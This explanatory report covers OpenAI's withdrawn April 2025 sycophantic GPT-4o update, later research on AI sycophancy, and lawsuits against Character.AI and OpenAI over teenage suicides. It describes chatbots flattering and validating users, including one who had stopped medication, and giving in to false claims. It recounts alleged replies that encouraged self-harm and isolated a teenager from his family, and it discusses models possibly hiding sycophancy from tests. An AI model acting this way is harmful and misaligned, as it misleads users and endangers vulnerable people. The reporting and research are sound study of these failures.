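# TechCrunch's coverage of ChatGPT sycophancy and chatbot harm lawsuits

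## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Families have also sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over harm to teenagers, and both companies have since changed their safeguards. TechCrunch, an American news site about technology and start-ups, reported on these events as they happened. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded the site in 2005, and Yahoo sold it to the investment firm Regent in March 2025. This account is based on court, company and government documents, research papers and other news outlets, without access to TechCrunch's own articles.

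AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Gushing praise is the form people notice, but a model is also sycophantic when it drops a correct answer because the user objects, or takes the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only the user's version.

Sycophancy comes partly from training. A company first trains a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come partly from checks on whether an answer is correct or safe, and partly from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. The trouble in April 2025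 arose because a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer, not that the answer was good.

### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By the weekend, users were posting examples of the new personality and complaining about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes within the week. TechCrunch spotted that post, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

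Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman wrote that free users were fully back on the old version and that paying users would follow (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). OpenAI published a first explanation the same day and a much longer postmortem on 2 May.

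Some of GPT-4o's replies were funny, but others were troubling. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a reply to a Reddit user who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. When another user wrote of feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model answered, in a screenshot that Nolan quoted, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". In an example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

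These are users' own reports and screenshots, and people share the striking ones, so they aren't evidence of how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI did not dispute the general picture, and said in its postmortem that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

### OpenAI's explanation

In its brief first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It added that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Willison found the post "relatively thin" and much preferred the postmortem of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

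In the postmortem, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. They included new ways of using feedback, the chatbot's memory of a user and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the model more sycophantic. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

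An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose training combines two scores, the main signal and user ratings, and gives ratings a weight w and the main signal the remaining 1 − w. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their totals are:

- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

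The flattering reply scores 0.5 + 0.4w and the honest one 0.8 − 0.4w, so flattery scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.30 and two separate changes each add 0.05. Either change alone brings w to 0.35, where the honest reply still scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Both together bring w to 0.40, where the flattering reply leads by the same margin. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and real training mixes many more than two signals, but the arithmetic makes its claim that individually harmless changes tipped the balance plausible.

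Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by hand, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

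The favourable A/B test result was weak evidence that the update was safe to release, and it was given too much weight. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward signal had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the model could be expected to do well on a test that counts them, however else it had changed. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, had made a similar guess before the postmortem came out. In a post that Nolan quoted, Piper suggested that flattering answers win a single side-by-side comparison but become unbearable when every answer is like that.

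OpenAI promised the following changes to its release process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the checks before deployment.
- Before some releases, volunteers would try the model in an "alpha" phase.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
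- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The Model Spec already prohibited flattering users when the update went out, but OpenAI had no test for it. Most of the list addresses that gap. It is unclear how much of the list OpenAI carried out. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

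### Was the update really the cause?

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't describe any experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal and kept everything else the same, a test one would want before blaming the signal.

The update's system message may have been a simpler part of the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the message had "unintended behavior effects", a remark also collected by Georgetown Law. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the fix. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and the later one an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had not confirmed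 the wording when Willison wrote about it. The company has since written that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does, so the prompt probably made the problem worse but was not its only cause.

A more serious objection is that the flattery began before 25 April. Altman's own post blamed the last couple of updates. CTV News found a user who had complained in late March that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and informative to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports an explanation posted by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. Parakhin wrote that when ChatGPT's memory feature was new, the plan was to let people read the profiles it had built of them, but they reacted badly to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies". By his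 account, the developers then hid the profiles and trained the model to be more agreeable, which it remains whether memory is on or off. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions this decision, and Parakhin's word is the only evidence for it here.

The broader point does not depend on Parakhin. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions to test the systems companies train to predict human preferences. These systems often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to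 take responsibility for their part in a conflict. A fault in one company's April release cannot explain sycophancy across 11 models, so OpenAI's explanation is best read as an account of why an existing problem suddenly got much worse.

That also limits what a rollback could do. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, worried that telling a model to stop being sycophantic might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Adler was guessing in the week of the rollback, but researchers have since run tests relevant to his concern.

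### Sycophancy in newer models

For its next main model, GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o, so even after the complaints and the rollback, GPT-4o was still much more sycophantic on this test than the models OpenAI released a few months later. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured a behavior it had just trained the model to reduce.

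Outside researchers also found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but they judged that it "remains sycophantic and rarely pushes back against the user". Their paper, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. They tested both models in the ordinary chat window and through the API, the interface that software developers use, and two human graders marked every reply. In the chat window, GPT-4o's average sycophancy score was 1.66 per turn and GPT-5's was 0.78. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, but the comparison between the models came out the same with either grader's scores.

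Most studies of sycophancy use the API, which can make a model look more or less sycophantic than it is in the chat window. GPT-4o looked worse through the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) found the reverse for a later model, ChatGPT-5.3, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The study counted a reply as sycophantic if, for instance, it softened warranted criticism, or if the model cleared both people in a quarrel when each described it from their own side. By this measure, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer app and 63.6% through the API. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini fell between 57% and 64% in their apps. The measure counts some ordinary tact as sycophancy, so 81.6% shouldn't be read as a failure rate. The 18-point gap between app and API is harder to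 dismiss because the prompts were identical.

Models give in more often as an argument goes on. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a stubborn, mistaken user who kept objecting for up to 25 turns, and recorded how often a model ended up asserting the falsehood in its own voice. On 100 questions with a false assumption built in, GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of the four commercial models, had failed on 25 by the fifth turn and on 65 by the twenty-fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 97. These totals include a few cases in which the model never had the right answer, two for GPT-5.6 Terra and six for Gemini. The researchers could also read the working notes of some models, though not OpenAI's. In at least half of the failures they examined, the notes still contained the correct answer when the model gave in, so more knowledge would not have prevented those failures.

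The result closest to Adler's worry comes from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and compared a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", with a leading one, "Luna is the better choice, right?" The older GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed slightly more often with the leading version, while GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with it 28 percentage points less often. Parikh then stated the same preference without "right?", as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including by 48 points in GPT-5.6-Luna.

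A model that had really learned to discount the user's wishes would have resisted both wordings. The failure to do so is roughly what one would expect if companies had trained newer models against an obvious form of the request. Parikh warns that a test built on a fixed phrase would then wrongly suggest that the problem had been fixed. But Parikh can't show that this is the cause, and the models had to answer yes or no about matters like cat names, so the result is some evidence for Adler but well short of proof.

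### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o outlasted the scandal by nearly a year, largely because some people loved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model for good, it wrote that those users had said they needed more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Altman had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025, so that share could still mean several hundred thousand people.

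OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access through the API, with no end date at that point. By then the model was also central to litigation, including a claim that its design had contributed to a teenager's death. Three days before the removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build their own replacements.

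## The lawsuits against Character.AI and the company's bankruptcy

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk with invented characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on Google's early chatbot LaMDA, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. Users create a character by writing a description and a greeting, and can then publish it for others to talk to. Many characters come from films, games and cartoons. Others present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). TechCrunch reported in May 2023 that the mobile app had passed 1.7 million installs in its first week. By October 2026 the platform had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent about two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department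 filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

People usually use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for a task, like answering a question or writing an email. A companion chatbot is built to play a character or keep up a personal relationship with the user, so the conversation itself is the purpose. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), Character.AI users talk with the same characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. Users can also rate replies from one to four stars, which mainly affects the character they are talking to. These ratings are much like the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery, but it is harder to say what counts as sycophancy in a companion chatbot. A user who asked for a devoted girlfriend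 character, for example, would think it a fault if she kept correcting him.

The two kinds of chatbot overlap. The subscribers who fought to keep GPT-4o had grown attached to a general assistant.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the case as the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. Tech Justice Law is one of two organisations that represented the family, so its account gives the family's side.

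Garcia alleged in her complaint that Sewell's mental health declined soon after he downloaded the app, and that he used it so compulsively that he lost sleep, had trouble at school and withdrew from other people. She also alleged that characters sent him romantic and sexual messages, and that one urged him to stay "loyal" to it. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, she alleged, no meaningful safeguard took effect and the character kept returning to the subject. By the family's account, he died immediately after a character told him to "come home" to her.

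Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and de Freitas personally, and Google. In 2024 Google had hired Shazeer and licensed the company's technology. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the value of that deal at $2.7 billion. Garcia alleged that Google had also helped develop and finance the chatbot. Google answered that it had no role in Sewell's death.

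Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists the claims, which in plain words were:

- Strict product liability: the app had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, and this caused the harm. Garcia would not have to prove that the company was careless.
- Negligence: the company failed to take reasonable care.
- Negligence per se: the company broke a law meant to protect people like Sewell, which counts as carelessness in itself.
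- Wrongful death and survivorship: a wrongful death claim is a claim by relatives that someone's fault caused a death, and a survivorship claim carries on a case the dead person could have brought.
- Loss of filial consortium: a parent lost a child's companionship.
- Unjust enrichment: the company kept a gain that it would be unfair to let it keep.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress: the company behaved outrageously, on purpose or recklessly, and caused severe distress.
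- Unfair and deceptive trade practices: the company broke Florida's consumer protection law.

Most of the legal argument was about product liability, a maker's responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a product with a dangerous design. The company treated the app's output as speech, and American law makes it very hard to sue anyone for the effects of their speech.

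### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In January 2025 the defendants filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case before trial because the complaint, even if true, does not support a legal claim. Character Technologies relied heavily on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argued that Garcia's suit "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the right of millions of users to receive protected speech.

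Character.AI's First Amendment argument has considerable merit. Courts have repeatedly used the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product liability suits against media and technology companies, including suits over a minor's suicide. The company made that point in its motion, and *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found "a mountain of case-law precedent" behind it. The company also compared its characters to the computer-controlled ones in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Garcia sought both damages and a court order changing how the chatbots worked, which would have affected every adult who used them.

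On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway granted the motions in part but let most of the case go ahead, including claims that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. She objected that the company's free speech argument listed similar media without explaining the similarity. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

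According to the Free Speech Center, she did accept that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. This seems odd given the rest of the ruling, because that right helps the company only if the chatbots' output is speech.

The judge left open whether chatbot outputs are speech, though some accounts made her ruling sound more final. Tech Justice Law writes that she "correctly concluded" that the outputs lack the human intent needed to be speech, and Courthouse News reported that she had found the company's language models "are not speech". She had said only that she was not prepared to hold that the outputs were speech, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the heading of that part of her order includes the words "at this stage". She also decided only that Garcia could try to prove that the app was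 defective, that it caused Sewell's death and that Google was liable, and other courts did not have to follow her ruling.

Free-speech advocates still objected. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called her treatment of the First Amendment "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, so in June 2025 FIRE submitted its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* to support an early appeal. FIRE argued that the question has "profound implications for free speech" because people now use AI to communicate and to look things up. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the decision.

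Their worry is reasonable. If chatbot output were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and neither the makers nor the users could easily invoke the First Amendment against the ban. But even if the output is speech, part of Garcia's case could survive. She also objected to a missing warning, to marketing aimed at children and to safeguards that did not activate, and a jury might judge some of these without punishing anyone for a character's words. That would be easy for the warning but harder for the safeguards, which are meant to change what the character says next. A trial would have had to decide where to draw the line between design and speech.

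### A settlement without a verdict

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several related ones without a trial, on terms they did not disclose. The court did not close Garcia's case until October, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

A settlement binds only the people who sign it and sets no precedent. No jury weighed the evidence about Sewell's death, and the judge never returned to the question she had put off. Because the sum is secret, outsiders can't use it to estimate how strong each side thought its case was. Families who sue another chatbot company can cite the May 2025 order, but only as one trial judge's provisional view.

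Other families sued after Garcia and made similar allegations. Two families in Texas sued in December 2024. One alleged that a character had brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son unprompted, and that a chatbot had likened his parents' limits on screen time to emotional abuse that might drive someone to murder. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, sued in September 2025. She had died by suicide in November 2023, about three months before Sewell, after confiding suicidal thoughts mainly to a chatbot based on a video game character.

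States have also sued Character.AI, and a settlement with families does not end those cases. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint on 8 January 2026, within days of the news that the families were settling. According to Jones, its main allegations include that Character.AI failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, and that it used what minors confided to improve its model while concealing this. An unredacted filing in October added allegations that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting. No court has established any of these allegations. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued over characters that presented themselves as licensed medical professionals.

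### Chapter 11

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid.

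Character.AI had always struggled to turn a profit, Harrison Dupré writes, and its bankruptcy documents showed that it had large legal fees and was spending more on running the platform than it earned. In court, the company also cited the high cost of developing AI entertainment. Litigation and regulators probably hastened the failure of a business that was already losing money, but the available accounts don't show how much each contributed.

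CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney made the first offer, of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. A year earlier, Character.AI had removed Disney's characters from its platform after Disney sent it a legal demand. The licence did not include the running service, the accounts or the stored conversations, and the company still needed a buyer for those.

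Several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit. On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale. They pointed out that the company's recent limits on users under 18 were voluntary, so a new owner could reverse them.

On 27 October the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who would advise the judge on what data the company could sell and on what terms. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". Smalley reports that its filing also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that, when asked whether it would share a user's conversations, answered "Not without your explicit permission". According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the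 company replied that its policy already permitted the transfer, and at a hearing on 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon only encouraged it to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered the appointment, and by 18 November Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, had the job.

### The chats for sale

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the platform. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the firm offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some liabilities, and would collect $350,000 if another bidder won. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the firm's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy.

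Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), it covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user. Some of the chats were sexual. In others, users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

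Over a year earlier, Garcia (2025) had objected in US Senate testimony to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", the kind of record the auction later put a price on.

The attorneys general objected mainly that the contract did not require the bidder to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and did not stop the bidder from reselling the data. The policy had contained the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general also noted that the only employee the bidder would have to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. They asked the judge to reject the bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

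According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, and the company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Constantin's *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats* (2026) dates the approval to 24 November.

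*Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks the bankruptcy, credits TechCrunch with a report on the states' challenge on 25 November. A later article on the site, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), credits TechCrunch with reporting the $10 million offer on 1 December, the day set for the auction.

### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million, nearly two and a half times the opening offer. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

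The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. If carried out, that would meet one of the states' central demands. The company argued that transferring other users' data was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the new owner would run the platform and existing users would want to keep their characters and old chats. The argument has some force, because a companion chatbot that lost its history would be useless to many of the people who pay for it. But it depends on the buyer's intentions. The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no contract term that would hold the buyer to them.

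The exclusion may also be narrower than it sounds. The states had asked the court to protect chats people wrote as minors, as well as sensitive chats by adults. If the company goes by a user's present age, a 19-year-old's conversations from age 15 will go to the buyer. So will those of any child who registered with a false date of birth.

The sale includes Character.AI's AI models, which the company trains on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting a minor's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them. There is a precedent for destroying the models as well. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data from children under 13. Jones notes that it is still unknown whether Character.AI used Sewell Setzer's chats for training.

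The sale needs Judge Shannon's approval, and the states still opposed it after the auction. He is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves, the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder.

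## The lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The flattering update that OpenAI later withdrew came out about two weeks after his death, so it can't have contributed. But Adam had been using GPT-4o, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, argue that the model was already dangerously sycophantic. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) called it the first known wrongful death lawsuit against the company.

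The Raines made seven claims, most of them similar to Megan Garcia's against Character.AI. Two are for strict product liability and two for negligence, with one of each based on defective design and the other on failure to warn. The remaining three are for wrongful death, survivorship and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards, including age verification for all users, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*.

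### What the Raines allege

Some of the allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote to Adam. Others concern what OpenAI's monitoring detected and the decisions the company made when it designed and released GPT-4o. The chat logs can settle much of the dispute over ChatGPT's replies, but resolving the other allegations depends on records that OpenAI holds.

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the Raine family's law firm, Edelson PC, describes a boy who began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was telling it that he was lonely and had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. The family alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from other people. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show, and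 added, "Still listening. Still your friend." The family also alleges that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods, and that it later discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note.

The Raines selected these passages from thousands of chats. They acknowledge that ChatGPT resisted some of the conversations and urged Adam to seek help, but say its resistance was easy to overcome.

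OpenAI runs an automatic moderation system that scores content for signs of self-harm. According to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that analysed the complaint, the Raines allege that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages, some with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not step in. They also allege that on the last day of Adam's life, the system gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to a photograph he uploaded that was connected with his plan, although he had raised the same subject in dozens of earlier exchanges.

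The 377 flags suggest that OpenAI's detection worked and nobody acted on it, while the 0% score suggests that the detection didn't work. Both allegations could be true if the system evaluated each item separately, without considering the previous months. A flag raised by software doesn't show that any employee saw it, so the Raines would need OpenAI's internal records to find out what happened to the flags.

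The parents object to GPT-4o's lasting memory of personal details, humanlike manner, "heightened sycophancy", tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They allege that OpenAI added these features to make users emotionally dependent, and cut safety testing short to compete with Google. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers intend to prove the company rushed the chatbot to market for profit. The lawyers point out that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. This is weak evidence of motive, because the rise could also reflect demand for everything else OpenAI was selling, not just the appeal of an emotionally warm chatbot.

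### The amended complaint

On 22 October 2025 the Raines filed an amended complaint accusing OpenAI of twice weakening its rules on self-harm before Adam died. The family's lawyers said this changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

The rules appear in the Model Spec and the guidelines that preceded it, all of which OpenAI published. By the Raines' account, they changed as follows:

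- Until May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
- From 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, it was supposed to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". It was also not to "encourage or enable self-harm".
- From 12 February 2025, OpenAI no longer listed suicide and self-harm as "disallowed content". ChatGPT was now supposed to be especially careful when a situation looked risky, and to try to prevent "imminent real-world harm".

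*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint written from the family's side, gives figures for what followed. In January, Adam had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. That share rose to 11% of 200 daily chats in March and 17% of 300 in April. The Raines call this a tenfold increase, which is right for the share, but the number of such chats grew much more, from at most about one a day to about 51.

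The timing only partly fits the Raines' theory. They say ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam by January, before the February change, so that change can't explain how those conversations began. It might explain why they became so frequent, but so might Adam's worsening state of mind. A new sentence in the Model Spec also doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. The Spec prohibited flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI released a flattering model anyway. The Raines would need evidence from inside OpenAI that it retrained or re-instructed ChatGPT to match the new wording, and that it did so to keep people talking.

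### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer, a defendant's formal response to a complaint, on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company made four main points:

- Adam had told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he ever used it.
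- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had said that he got detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website.
- He had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

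ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a crisis line more than 100 times and also, in other replies, given him the encouragement his parents describe, so the two sides' accounts conflict less than they seem to. If there were about 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, roughly three-quarters of the 377 flagged messages drew no referral. Neither side's published account shows whether each referral answered a different flagged message. A jury would also have to consider how much a referral matters when the chatbot continues the conversation afterwards.

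### Defect, causation and foreseeability

At trial, the Raines would have to show that their claims were more likely true than not. OpenAI would not have to prove what caused Adam's death, although a defendant usually has to prove its own defences, such as a user's misuse of the product.

The first dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If a court agreed, the Raines could still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

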